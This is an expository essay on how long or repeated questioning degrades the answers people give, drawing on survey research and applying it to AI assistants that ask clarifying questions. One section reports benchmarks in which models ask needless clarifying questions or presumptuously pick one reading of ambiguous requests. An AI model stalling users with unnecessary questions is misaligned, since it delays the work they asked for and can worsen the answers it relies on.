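# When questioning users degrades the preferences an assistant elicits from them

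## What clarifying questions demand of people, and how their answers go wrong

An AI assistant rarely gets a complete description of its task, so it can ask clarifying questions, before or during the task, about what the request left open. Some concern facts, such as the departure airport. Others are a form of preference elicitation, which means asking people what they want so that a system can act on it. Survey researchers and psychologists studied how people answer questions about themselves long before software asked any, and most of what is known about how those answers go wrong comes from their work.

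Suppose someone writes "plan me a week in Portugal in May" and the assistant replies with twelve questions, one at a time, on topics such as budget, hotels, museums and insurance. The first few answers are probably careful, but by the ninth the person may be typing "either is fine" to get to the plan. The concern is that many questions impose a burden (the time, effort and annoyance of answering, whether measured or felt), that this burden makes people answer less carefully, and that their answers get worse as a result. The assistant then misunderstands what the user wants and makes a worse plan than it would have made after three questions, or after none. None of these steps is certain. An annoyed person can still answer accurately, and a wrong answer about museums does no harm if the plan would have included the same museums anyway.

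### The work of answering

Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, described answering an attitude question as four steps: understanding the question, recalling relevant beliefs and feelings, forming a judgement from them, and reporting it. A traveller asked "How important is it to you to stay near the centre?" has to decide what counts as near, remember a past stay at a hotel by the motorway, weigh that memory against the price of central rooms, and turn the result into "quite important" or a 4 out of 5. Errors can enter at each step, and some have nothing to do with tiredness, since even alert and willing people can misunderstand an ambiguous question and answer it wrongly.

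All this takes effort, and people economise on it. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, brought Herbert Simon's word for settling for "good enough" into survey research. Satisficing, in this setting, means giving an answer that will do instead of working out the best answer. Krosnick's fuller account of 1991 names three causes: a difficult task, low ability and low motivation. Roberts, Gilbert and colleagues (2019), in *Satisficing in Surveys*, reproduce his formula for how they combine:

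p(satisficing) = a₁(task difficulty) / [a₂(ability) × a₃(motivation)]

The a's are weights. Nothing keeps the ratio below one, so it can't be a probability, but the formula implies that halving a person's motivation doubles the tendency to satisfice at every level of difficulty. The added satisficing is therefore greatest on the hard questions. The number of questions does not appear in the formula, but it affects motivation, since Krosnick expected people who face one demanding question after another to "compromise their standards". On this account, people should answer a question about dates fairly reliably even when it comes twelfth, but a question about trade-offs, such as how much extra they would pay for a sea view, less reliably.

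Krosnick also distinguished weak satisficing from strong satisficing. In weak satisficing, people go through all four steps less thoroughly, and so take the first acceptable option or agree with whatever the question asserts. In strong satisficing, they skip steps altogether. They may say "don't know", give every item the same rating, endorse the status quo, or pick at random. Researchers mostly infer satisficing from these signs and from how quickly people answer. The table pairs the signs with the trip example and gives the number of articles on each from Roberts and colleagues' review of 141 articles published from 1987 to 2015. An article counts as "for" if it reported at least one significant effect in the direction the theory predicts, and as "against" if it reported one in the opposite direction.

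| Sign | In the trip dialogue | Articles | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option order (first or last) | Takes the first of four hotels | 33 | 22 | 6 |
| Agreement | "Yes" to every proposal | 24 | 8 | 6 |
| "Don't know" | "No idea, you decide" | 38 | 24 | 8 |
| Identical answers | "Quite important" each time | 37 | 15 | 12 |
| Pace | One-word replies, at once | 20 | 10 | 8 |

The support is decent for option order and "don't know" answers, but thin for agreement and identical answers. Roberts and colleagues suggest that people and cultures differ in their readiness to agree for reasons unrelated to effort. Among articles that examined each cause separately, 58 of 78 found a significant effect for difficulty, 39 of 57 for motivation, and 39 of 64 for ability. Only half of the 64 articles that could have tested the causes in combination reported an interaction, although the formula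 implies one because it multiplies causes together. These figures count articles, so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one, and journals tend to prefer positive results.

The signs themselves are also ambiguous, because truthful answers can show them. A traveller who doesn't care about hotels will answer the hotel questions quickly, identically and with "you decide".

### Errors that blur and errors that shift

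Satisficers still pay some attention to the question, whereas in careless responding the person answers with little or no regard to what it says. Acquiescence is the tendency to say yes or agree regardless of the question. A question-order effect is a change in the answer to one question caused by the questions before it. Some people also answer no to a filter question, which determines whether follow-up questions are asked, to avoid the follow-ups. Survey researchers call this motivated underreporting.

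Whether these errors are random or biased matters a good deal for an assistant. Suppose the traveller's real ceiling is €1,500. If hurried answers fall anywhere between €1,200 and €1,800, the error is random and the assistant's estimate is imprecise. If the answers stay near €1,200 because the assistant mentioned that figure first, the error is a bias and the estimate is consistently too low. A pollster who averages over a thousand people can tolerate random error because it largely cancels out, but a larger sample doesn't remove bias. An assistant has one user and usually gets one answer per question, so it can't average out random error either.

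Acquiescence is a particular problem here because it pulls answers towards whatever the assistant has proposed. If the assistant asks "You'd like a hire car, right?" and the user says yes, the answer is weak evidence of what the user wants, yet the assistant becomes more confident in its guess.

Answer accuracy is the probability that an answer matches what the person wants, or the known fact it is checked against. Suppose the traveller picks at random between two options one time in ten and otherwise answers correctly. Answer accuracy is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%. If the errors are independent, the chance that every answer is right is 86% after three questions and 54% after twelve. The longer dialogue collects more wrong answers (and more right ones) even though the traveller has not tired. To show that questioning degrades the answers, a study has to find that accuracy per answer falls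 as questions accumulate.

People's answers vary even when the questions place no burden on them. Zaller and Feldman (1992) observed that people who are asked the same political question in several interviews often change their answer. They argued that most people respond from whatever ideas are at the top of their heads at that moment. If a user gives two different answers a week apart, this may be the only reason.

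### Counted burden and felt burden

The first link in the chain, from many questions to burden, depends on more than the number of questions. In *Response Burden*, Yan and Williams (2022) distinguish objective burden, such as the number of questions or the minutes they take, from the burden a person feels. They treat objective burden as one cause of felt burden, along with motivation, the difficulty of the questions and the person's opinion of the survey.

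The number of tasks people do and the time they take can be a poor guide to how burdened people feel. Yan and Williams describe a 2019 study by Read, who followed people through four weeks of tasks in an app. He compared the number of app uses and the time they took with how interesting, difficult and worthwhile people found the work and how likely they were to take part. Number and time bore little relation to the other measures, and felt burden showed no consistent trend over the four weeks. In a web survey from 2006, Galesic asked people about burden as they went along. Those who felt more burdened were more likely to quit, and so were those who had been told the survey would take longer, but the advertised length had no direct effect on how burdened people felt.

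So the number of questions is a poor measure of annoyance. Yan and Williams also argue that the burden people feel can change during a survey, rising sharply after one hard or sensitive question and falling with a helpful feature, such as a running total under a column of figures. By that reasoning, twelve quick choices might burden the traveller less than one request to rank nine towns.

Yan and Williams list quitting, skipped questions and mental shortcuts among the consequences of burden. If a traveller closes the window, the assistant can recognise that answers are missing, but if the traveller stays and clicks through, the bad answers look like any others.

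### What to check an answer against

Judging whether an answer got worse requires a standard to compare it with. The clearest standard is a known fact. If a traveller says their passport is valid until 2029, a researcher can check the passport. No such document records what a person wants, but a researcher can compare the answer with a later choice, such as whether someone who asked for a quiet hotel then booked the quiet one. Later choices are closer to what an assistant needs to predict, but people choose among the options in front of them, and they change their minds for good reasons. A researcher can also ask someone who knows the person. A spouse may know that "I like walking" means two kilometres, but spouses also guess, and they are likely to be better at reporting habits than wishes for a country neither has visited.

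Researchers have seldom applied such standards. Of the 141 articles that Roberts and colleagues reviewed, five looked at accuracy. The rest relied on signs like those in the table, skipped items, or consistency between answers. Most of that literature is therefore evidence about whether difficulty or low motivation reduces effort, not about how much less accurate the answers became. Consistency is a weak substitute for accuracy because a person who says yes to every question is consistent whether or not the answers are true.

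### Preferences that form in the asking

All these standards assume that the person had an answer before the question came. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) reviewed some 25 years of experiments suggesting that people often did not. Economic theories of choice assume that the way a preference is elicited does not change which of two options a person prefers. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this on the floor of a Las Vegas casino with pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each bet is worth nine chips on average.

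Players first chose between a safer bet and a long shot, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each. The choices split about evenly, but 87% of the people who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot. The favoured explanation is that people pay more attention to the amounts of money when they set a price, and give more weight to the chance of winning when they choose.

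Carelessness does not explain these reversals well. The economists Grether and Plott set out to discredit the finding and gave people special incentives to think harder, but the reversals persisted. Later experimenters eliminated them, but only in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, none of which a clarifying dialogue offers. An assistant that asks "beach hotel or city hotel?" may therefore learn something different from one that asks "what would you pay for each?", even if the traveller gives both questions full attention.

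Slovic opens with a story about baseball umpires, one of whom says of his calls, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Likewise, if the traveller had never weighed sea against city, there was no earlier answer for question eleven to corrupt. We can then only compare a hurried answer with a more considered one, neither of which is the original, and ask which the person would be happier to live with.

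Slovic and two colleagues argued in 1993 that people who elicit values should work as architects, who build something defensible, rather than as archaeologists, who uncover what is already there. On that view, an assistant can improve a traveller's preference with a good series of questions, and stopping after two may leave the traveller with a flimsy one. However, Slovic limits the constructive account to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. A nut allergy or the date of a cousin's wedding exists before anyone asks, so an answer about either is worse if it is less accurate.

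### Why developers want assistants to ask more

Most recent evidence suggests that current assistants ask too few questions. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, observed that language models tend to pick one reading of an ambiguous request and answer it. They speculated, without testing it, that the habit comes from training on the judgements of raters who see only one reply at a time, so that a complete but presumptuous answer looks better than a question. Their remedy was to judge a question by the answer the model gives after the user replies. With simulated users (language models that play the user in training or testing), this made models 4 to 5% better at matching the answers that different users had in mind.

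Models have remained reluctant to ask clarifying questions over several generations. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models rarely ask for clarification when they answer ambiguous questions. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 sessions on office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on paired tasks. The models acted correctly in 80.6% of cases where they should have acted, but held back correctly in only 59.1% of cases where they should have refused or asked.

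Most newer models still rarely ask questions. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) had nine models carry out web tasks for simulated users who left things unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked anything in more than 5% of cases.

Developers can train models to be less reluctant to ask clarifying questions. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025), reinforcement learning raised a model's score on a writing task from 0.50 to 0.65. A model trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asks for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions.

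Models also ask unnecessary questions. Pu and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, found that GPT-5.2 asked for needless clarification in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything. In *Ambig-DS* (2026), a prompt that encouraged questions led models to ask many even on fully specified tasks, while a prompt that discouraged questions often led them to resolve real ambiguities without asking. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, found that the rate of asking varied more with the software around the model than with the model itself.

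Asking more questions does not help by itself either. Li and colleagues recorded 609 questions, of which only 24% were about something the user had left out and 53% were about something the user had already covered. When they forced GPT-6 Astra to ask before acting, it asked 2.4 questions per case, and the share of requirements it met went from 0.434 to 0.421, a change within the margin of error. Simulated users do not get bored unless someone programs them to, so boredom is unlikely to explain this result, and questions can fail to help simply because they are bad.

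Applying the survey evidence to assistants requires extrapolation, because a long survey can run to hundreds of items, while an assistant today asks two or three questions, if it asks any. The twelve in the trip example are a lot for an assistant but would make a very short survey. Survey respondents also gain almost nothing from answering accurately, whereas travellers get a better holiday, which should keep them making an effort. But they are waiting for a plan, and each further question delays it.

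## Whether later answers in long questionnaires get worse

Comparing a person's fortieth answer with their fourth reveals little about tiredness, because the two questions differ. Researchers therefore ask everyone the same questions and randomly vary whether these come early or late, or whether the questionnaire is long or short. Most of these experiments test whether people make less effort when there are many questions, by counting signs such as hurried or identical answers. A few test whether the answers get worse, by checking them against a known fact or another person's report, and their results conflict.

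### Signs of falling effort

Galesic and Bosnjak (2009), in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, used a Croatian web survey with 20 blocks of related questions, varying the position of the blocks and the announced length of the survey. Of the people told it would take 10 minutes, 75% started it, compared with 65% of those told 20 minutes and 62% of those told 30. People answered later questions faster and more uniformly, and they wrote less in response to open-ended ones. Galesic and Bosnjak had also expected people to skip more of the later questions, but Roberts, Eva and colleagues (2010), in *Data Quality in Telephone Surveys and the Effect of Questionnaire Length*, describe that effect as weak.

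People may answer faster just because they have got used to the format. A shorter written answer is more clearly a loss if it drops details of what the person wants, such as when "somewhere warm by the sea, without too many steps" becomes "somewhere warm".

People's written answers get much shorter just before they quit a survey. Galesic's *Dropouts on the Web* followed 958 unemployed Croatians through a similar survey. Those who eventually quit wrote 95 characters per open answer in most blocks, but 49 in the last block they completed. They also answered 89% of the questions in that block, compared with 94% in earlier blocks. An assistant could watch for this, since a user whose replies suddenly halve in length may be about to give up.

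Roberts and colleagues looked for other signs of worse answers in telephone interviews in Germany, Hungary, Poland and Switzerland. The interviews lasted about 60, 45 or 30 minutes, and the same 46 questions on wellbeing came after 141, 86 or 36 others. The researchers scored each answering habit from 0 to 1. On scales with a label for every option, the score for choosing the first option was 0.39 among people who had already answered 141 questions and 0.34 among those who had answered 36. For the last option, the scores were 0.25 and 0.21. The 141-question group also chose the ends of numbered scales more often. But they were no more likely to agree with statements or give identical ratings, and the 36-question group chose the middle option more often, which the researchers had not predicted.

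These differences are hard to interpret because the 36-question group answered on a different day. They had completed one half-hour interview and agreed to a second, and they were older and in worse health than the others. When the researchers adjusted for such differences, the effects shrank, and only the preferences for the ends and the middle of scales remained clear. Comparing the people who had already answered 141 questions with those who had answered 86 is fairer, because both groups did everything in one sitting. Their summary scores differed significantly on only one sign, a preference for the lower end of numbered scales (0.14 against 0.11).

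### Longer versions with no visible harm

In *Surely Shorter is Better?*, Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues (2025) sent 4,000 Austrian households one of two versions of the European Social Survey, to fill in online or on paper. The full version had 274 questions and an announced length of 50 minutes, and the short one had 182 questions and an announced length of 35. Both took about ten minutes longer than announced. The short version had a slightly higher response rate, 38% against 34%.

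Among the people who took part, the extra 92 questions made no detectable difference. Out of 121 questions that both versions put to everyone, people skipped 3.4 on average in the long version and 3.2 in the short one. Both versions ended with a section that included 21 questions on personal values, and the ratings there varied just as much in the long version. The researchers also compared two statements that ought to pull in opposite directions, one saying that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish and the other that the respondent would be ashamed of a gay relative. Answers to the two correlated at −0.64 in the long version and −0.58 in the short one, so if anything the longer questionnaire did slightly better. Paper mattered far more than length, since people who answered on paper skipped more than twice as many questions as people who answered online. (The two groups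 chose their format, so they may have differed to begin with.)

But both Austrian versions were long, at 35 and 50 minutes. If effort falls during the first half hour and then levels off, comparing them will not show the fall. Every household also got €5 in advance, and people who finished got a voucher for €10 or €25.

An experiment in Malawi tested shorter interviews by randomly assigning people to phone interviews of 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The review *Computer-Assisted Mobile Phone Interviews in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* reports that more than 94% of people cooperated and finished at every length, and that longer interviews did not have more skipped questions or suspiciously round ages. It also describes an Ethiopian survey in which people reported a less varied diet when the food questions came later, so the evidence from phone interviews is mixed.

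Adding questions at the end of a questionnaire does not necessarily worsen the answers at the beginning. In *Does length of questionnaire matter?*, a randomised trial among women aged 70 and over, lengthening the questionnaire from five pages to seven reduced the number of replies but did not seem to affect answers near the front. This is a reason to ask the most important questions first, however many there are.

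### Checking late answers against something else

Chernesky, Voia and Huynh (2026), in *I Am So Tired! I Don't Know What to Do!*, could tell whether late answers were wrong because they asked questions with known answers. In November 2020 the Bank of Canada ran a survey of about 50 questions that took roughly 20 minutes. It included three standard financial literacy questions, on compound interest, inflation and spreading risk. The survey randomly assigned 1,946 people to get these three questions at the start and another 1,946 to get them near the end.

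Placing the questions late in the survey lowered the share of correct answers by 6 percentage points on inflation, 8 on compound interest and 16 on risk. Most of this drop was matched by a rise in "don't know" answers. Wrong answers increased significantly only on compound interest, by 3 points. As a check, the researchers compared the two groups' answers to a question about cash holdings, which came in the middle of the survey for everyone, and found similar amounts.

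Chernesky and colleagues explain the result by proposing that people attempt a question only if the effort seems worthwhile, which is less likely when they are tired or bored. Some people who could have found the right answer at the start therefore don't try at the end. That would explain why education made a difference. People with only a high-school education gave 0.33 fewer correct answers out of three when the questions came late. The drop was about half as large for university graduates, who presumably find the questions easier.

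An assistant can recognise a "don't know", but the remaining answers also become less reliable. Suppose that, when the risk question comes at the start, 60 people in 100 answer it correctly, 15 answer wrongly and 25 say they don't know. If asking it late turns 16 of the correct answers into "don't know", the share of correct answers among those given falls from 80% (60 of 75) to 75% (44 of 59).

Answers to personality questions deteriorated much less. In *Stop With the Questions Already!*, Bowling, Gibson and DeSimone (2022) ran two experiments, with 244 and 461 participants, using questionnaires of more than 300 items. They placed a block of scales (sets of statements that together measure one trait or attitude) at either the beginning or the end. Each participant also recruited an informant, who separately described the participant's personality, attitudes and behaviour. In the second experiment,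 94% of the informants were romantic partners.

In both experiments, the scales performed about as well at the end of the questionnaire as they did earlier. If people at the end had been answering without reading, their self-descriptions should have matched their partners' accounts less closely and been worse at predicting the behaviour the partners reported. The result is a little surprising, because Bowling, Gibson and two other colleagues reported in 2021 that individual people answer more carelessly as they go through a questionnaire. But people willing to recruit a partner for a study may be more conscientious than most.

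The difficulty of the questions may explain why the Canadian and the personality experiments disagree. Most people already know whether they are tidy or quick to anger, but they have to work out compound interest. In Krosnick's formula for satisficing, lower motivation worsens answers more when questions are difficult, and the Canadian results partly fit this. The drop was largest on the risk question, which the researchers thought respondents found difficult, but it was smaller on inflation than on compound interest, supposedly the easiest of the three. For the traveller planning a week in Portugal, "Do you like to get up early?" resembles a personality item, while "How much more would you pay to avoid a stopover?" is closer to the compound-interest question. The stopover answer would probably suffer more late in a dialogue, though none of these experiments tested questions of that kind.

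### How effort can fall while answers hold up

Even a large rise in carelessness may barely affect how well answers predict something else. Suppose that a share c of people answer a scale at random, with the same average and spread as everyone else, and that the others answer as carefully as before. If careful answers correlate with informants' reports at r, the correlation for the whole group is

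observed correlation = (1 − c) × r

If r is 0.40, an increase in carelessness from 5% to 15% lowers the observed correlation only from 0.38 to 0.34, so the scale looks almost as good as before.

A difference that small is also very hard to detect. The larger experiment by Bowling, Gibson and DeSimone had about 230 people in each position. With groups of that size, comparing one correlation has an 80% chance of detecting a fall only if the correlation drops from 0.38 to about 0.14. They compared several scales, which helps, but they could still have missed a modest decline. Their result makes a collapse in quality after 300 items unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller loss that would matter over many conversations.

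Scales also hide errors in single answers, because they average the answers to several statements. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that does not come from random error. If each statement has reliability ρ and the errors are independent, a scale of k statements has reliability kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). If tiredness lowers ρ from 0.40 to 0.30, a single statement loses a quarter of its reliability, while a scale of five statements loses about a ninth, falling from 0.77 to 0.68. An assistant that asks only one question about hotels would have the larger loss, because it has no other answers to average.

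Galesic also found less effort without a clear difference in content. People who quit the Croatian survey had written less than half as much in their open answers as people who finished, and had skipped more questions. Yet when the announced length was 10 or 20 minutes, the two groups' answers to 173 closed questions differed about as often as chance would produce. At 30 minutes they differed slightly more often, but not after adjustment for age, education and similar characteristics. This is less reassuring for an assistant than for a pollster, because an assistant needs each user's answers to be right, and two groups can have the same average even if many people in one of them answer wrongly.

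In preference elicitation, an answer needs to predict what the person wants. If a traveller types "quite important" in half a second and then books the central hotel, the haste did no harm. Signs of low effort are still useful to an assistant because it can see them during the conversation, whereas it learns only later, if ever, whether an answer was accurate. But an increase in these signs is weak evidence that the assistant has misread someone's preferences. The informant reports are more relevant to an assistant, and experiments in which people make thirty choices in a row are more relevant still.

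### Asking often or asking a lot at once

An assistant may ask its daily users a few questions each time or a long list now and then. Psychologists face the same choice in experience sampling, where a phone prompts people several times a day to report what they are doing and how they feel. In *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden, compliance, within-person variance*, Hasselhorn, Ottenstein and Lischetzke (2021) tested the effects of questionnaire frequency and length separately.

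In the first of two experiments, 313 students received either three or nine questionnaires a day for a week. Those who received nine felt more burdened, but they completed about the same share of their questionnaires, and the researchers found no loss of quality in their answers. In the second experiment, 282 students answered either 33 or 82 questions three times a day for two weeks. The longer questionnaire did not make students feel more burdened or respond to fewer prompts. But their mood ratings varied less from one occasion to the next, and there was a weaker connection between how outgoing and how happy they were at a given moment.

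Feeling burdened and giving worse answers did not go together in either experiment. Students who felt more burdened answered as well as the others, and students whose answers became more uniform did not report more burden. An assistant that used complaints to decide when to stop asking questions would have been wrong in both cases.

Flatter ratings suggest that people had started to answer from habit. *The Effects of Design Choices in Ambulatory Assessment Studies on Participant Burden* (Hasselhorn, 2023), a dissertation on the same two experiments, supports this reading. Nine questionnaires a day did not increase careless responding, but longer questionnaires made answers depend more on response styles, which are habits such as favouring one part of the scale whatever the question. However, ratings of how outgoing students were did not flatten, and there is no outside measure of mood to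 show which group was more accurate.

Earlier experiments had mixed results on what makes people feel burdened. In a 2003 experiment by Stone and others, described by Hasselhorn and colleagues, pain patients felt more burdened the more questionnaires they received each day, up to twelve. In a later experiment by Eisele and others, students found nine questionnaires a day no more burdensome than three, but they found 60 questions at a time more burdensome than 30 and completed fewer of the longer questionnaires. More frequent prompts did not lower the share that people answered in any of the five earlier experiments that varied frequency. On this evidence, asking two questions on each of five days is probably safer than asking ten on one day. That is a long extrapolation, though, because even the "short" questionnaire in the second Hasselhorn experiment had 33 items.

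People also answer faster when questionnaires are repeated over days. In *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2026) examined 22,531 prompts that 706 American adults answered, at up to 42 a week. Response times fell by 32% over the week, mostly within the first nine prompts. In another study they cite, extremely fast responding rose from 3% to 8% over 49 questionnaires in seven days. They point out that practice can also make people faster, and that speed may be unrelated to accuracy.

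Another of their examples is more worrying because it includes an objective measure. As a study of adolescents went on, the participants' reports of their time on social media matched the measured time less and less well. Stone and colleagues think carelessness could be the reason. They also cite experiments in which people read anxiety questions differently after answering many of them, and had to feel more anxious before they would call themselves anxious. A traveller who tells an assistant every morning how tired they are might shift in the same way, and the assistant would then wrongly conclude that they were less tired.

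### What people expect beforehand

How long people expect a questionnaire to be can matter separately from its actual length. Sandelin (2022), in *Effects of questionnaire length*, cites several studies in which longer web surveys didn't deter people when the invitation didn't mention the length. In other studies, announcing a longer completion time lowered the response rate.

Galesic gave everyone the same 20 blocks of questions in random order, but told them the questionnaire would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Compared with the 10-minute group, the risk of quitting was about 20% higher in the 20-minute group and 40% higher in the 30-minute group. Announcing 30 minutes also lowered the interest people reported after each block by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. The burden they felt rose by only 0.1 points, which was within the margin of error.

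Burden also grew very little as people went on, rising by less than 0.2 points from the first block to the twentieth, other things being equal. Blocks that took longer felt more burdensome, but blocks with more questions felt, if anything, slightly less so, perhaps because those with fewer questions often asked people to write. People answered more of a block's questions, and wrote more, when they had found the previous block interesting and easy. An assistant that has to ask a tedious question might therefore do better to ask it after one the traveller enjoys thinking about.

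The two groups' quitting rates are not entirely comparable, because Galesic did not want to mislead anyone about the length and so told participants when the main part was over and that they could continue if they wished. The 10-minute group saw this message after the fifth block and the 20-minute group after the twelfth. Even so, 28% of the people who started the 10-minute version completed all 20 blocks. An assistant could make a similar offer, telling the traveller after three questions that it has enough for a first plan and that a few more answers would improve it. Some people would probably accept, but the share may differ from that in the Croatian survey, where respondents were not waiting for a plan.

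## Answering no to avoid more questions

In most of the experiments described so far, people could shorten the questionnaire only by quitting. A filter question gives them an easier way, because answering no skips the follow-up questions. Experiments on filter questions therefore test whether expecting more questions directly leads people to answer falsely.

Surveys ask filter questions in two formats. *Misreporting Among Reluctant Respondents* (Bach, Eckman and Daikeler, 2020) illustrates them with work histories. In the interleafed format, the interviewer asks "Have you ever held a full-time job?", and anyone who says yes has to give the dates, hours and industry of the latest one before the interviewer moves on to part-time jobs. In the grouped format, the interviewer asks about full-time jobs, part-time jobs and self-employment first, and then collects the details for each yes. Both formats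 use the same questions, but people in the interleafed format soon learn that a yes leads to more questions, while people in the grouped format have already answered the filters by the time they find out.

### Checking the answers against records

Early experiments asked about mental health, and people said yes to fewer of the later filters in the interleafed format. They might have been avoiding a painful subject rather than a long interview, so Kreuter and colleagues, in *The effects of asking filter questions in interleafed versus grouped format* (2011), asked mainly about non-sensitive topics. The gap between formats generally remained. It grew with the number of filters and was larger when the follow-ups were more difficult, as one would expect if people were avoiding work.

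The format that gets fewer yeses is not necessarily less accurate, though. Acquiescence could produce the same gap if a quick run of yes/no questions led people to say yes to things that weren't true. Suppose 34 people in 100 report a part-time job in the interleafed format and 40 in the grouped format. If motivated underreporting explains the gap, the interleafed format missed six people whose records show a part-time job, whereas if acquiescence explains it, the grouped format counted six people whose records show none.

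Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014) carried out this test in *Assessing the Mechanisms of Misreporting to Filter Questions in Surveys*. In 2011 they interviewed by telephone a sample of adults drawn from German labour market records. The interview had 18 filter questions about clothing purchases, past jobs and sources of income, each with four follow-ups, so someone who said yes to every filter was asked 72 more questions.

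Eckman and colleagues linked the answers to administrative records and found strong support for motivated underreporting and less for acquiescence. The grouped format produced more accurate answers to the filter questions. In the interleafed format, by their account, people learned that filters trigger follow-ups and began to answer no. The underreporting did not always occur.

Kreuter and colleagues had also checked some answers, and they found no evidence that the grouped format reduced error. The 2014 experiment probably deserves more weight because it was designed to separate the two explanations. Still, very few of the many experiments that compared the number of yeses have checked whether those answers were true.

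### How many yeses go missing

Eckman (2021), in *Underreporting of Purchases in the US Consumer Expenditure Survey*, estimated the size of the gap. In a web survey, 2,198 members of an online panel were randomly assigned to one of the two formats and answered 16 filters about household spending. Eckman then used their answers to estimate how people in the US government's spending survey, which uses the interleafed format, would have answered in the grouped format. The table shows the percentage of filters that people answered with yes.

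| Topic | Web survey, interleafed | Web survey, grouped | Government survey, interleafed | Government survey, grouped (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities | 40.5 | 45.7 | 47.4 | 46.6 |
| Clothing | 32.7 | 42.1 | 24.5 | 34.8 |
| Insurance | 37.9 | 40.9 | 31.3 | 35.7 |
| All | 36.8 | 42.9 | 33.8 | 38.7 |

If the grouped answers in the web survey were all correct, the interleafed format lost about one in seven yes answers, and more than one in five for clothing. Eckman had no records to check whether the grouped answers were correct, and the estimates for the government survey also assume that the panel members resemble its respondents after the model adjusts for characteristics such as age and income. Eckman cites two other American experiments. One used 304 face-to-face interviews and found a gap of 3.3 points, which was within the margin of error. The other, a web survey of 1,215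 people, found a gap of 11.4 points.

The government survey shows no clear gap for utilities. Eckman suggests this may be because most people answer the utilities questions before those on clothing and insurance, so they have had less chance to learn the pattern. The web survey fits that explanation. It presented the three topics in random order, and the topics that came second and third got fewer yeses than the one that came first.

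Eckman's *Motivated Misreporting* lists several cases where researchers expected the effect to appear or grow, but it did not. People who answered on smartphones did not say yes to fewer filter questions, though their follow-up answers were worse. Among more than 10,000 people who completed all four interviews of the government survey, answer quality did not decline and tended to improve, though anyone who had learned to say no during the first interview had little left to learn. Bach and colleagues expected the people least likely to take part in a survey to underreport most, but found only limited evidence of this. An assistant probably can't tell from how reluctant users seem which ones will say no to avoid more questions.

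### When a topic comes late

Household surveys in poorer countries have tested something related. They kept the format the same and randomly varied when a topic came up.

Jeong, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exhaustive or Exhausting?*, shuffled three blocks of topics in interviews of about two and a half hours in rural Liberia and Malawi. This moved a given question by up to about half an hour, and they expressed the results as the effect of a full hour's delay. When interviewers read out a list, such as some 35 foods, an extra hour lowered the share of items people reported by 10 to 19% in the four categories with a detectable effect. The effects were larger when people had to say for themselves how many items there were, and the number of money transfers they said they had given fell by 64%. Jeong and colleagues describe all these drops, from 10 to 64%, as an increase in skipping.

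Reported food spending fell by 25%, about twice the drop in the number of foods reported, so people who still mentioned a food may also have reported spending less on it. But an extra hour had no detectable effect on how many savings, loans, farm tools or durable goods people reported from the lists.

These drops could come from tiredness or from having learned that answering no saves time. To help tell which, Jeong and colleagues looked at shorter phone interviews with people who had already been through at least half a dozen rounds of them. These people already knew the pattern, so if learning were the only cause, they should have underreported as much early in the interview as late. They still reported less later on, which suggests that tiredness matters. This doesn't rule out motivated underreporting, since a tired person has more reason to use a shortcut they already know. Interviewers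 may also contribute. In a German survey, face-to-face interviewers, whose pay depended on the number of interviews, tended to collect fewer yeses to filter questions as they gained experience, while telephone interviewers on hourly pay tended to collect more.

In rural Ghana, Ambler and colleagues asked one person in each household about every member's work and randomized the order of the members. *Are we done yet?* reports that moving someone back by one place reduced the number of activities reported for that person by 2.2%. Overall, about one activity in twelve went unreported. For women and young people it was closer to one in nine, partly because they tended to come later in the list and partly because a late position reduced the number of activities reported for them more than it did for others.

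An experiment in Bangladesh, published in 2025, found no such effect in its full sample. Interviewers asked 3,931 people about 41 kinds of household assets, with two follow-up questions for each yes, starting either five minutes or about seventy minutes into the interview. People asked early reported 0.15 more assets, on an average of 11.5, a difference well within the margin of error. The difference was 0.29 assets among people from larger households and 0.36 among those with less than six years of schooling. Both subgroup differences were statistically significant, but they are tentative because they came from an exploratory analysis that the researchers had not registered in advance.

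Interview length may explain part of the disagreement. In Liberia and Malawi, the shuffled blocks began only after about 80 minutes on average, by which time most of the Bangladeshi interviews were over. But length can't be the full explanation, because in the Ethiopian phone survey mentioned earlier, a delay of only 15 minutes reduced the variety of foods people reported by 8 to 17%.

These household experiments randomized the order of questions, so they show that a question's position changed the answers. None of them compared the answers with records, so we can't tell which answers were closer to the truth. The Bangladesh researchers point out that people might need time to warm up, in which case the later answers would be more accurate.

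### Why the error is a bias

When motivated underreporting occurs, it always makes estimates of spending or work too low, because people deny things that are true. It also makes a "no" less trustworthy than a "yes". In Eckman's web survey, 63.2% of the interleafed answers were something other than "yes". If the grouped answers were correct, 6.1 of those percentage points were false, or about one "no" in ten.

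A false no is also harder to discover than a false yes, because it leads to no follow-up questions that could expose it. Clark-Fobia, Kephart and Nelson (2018), in *A Qualitative Study on the Effects of Grouped versus Interleafed Filter Questions*, describe a woman who said yes to many expenses, then changed a lot of them to no when the follow-ups revealed that she had reported the same purchases twice.

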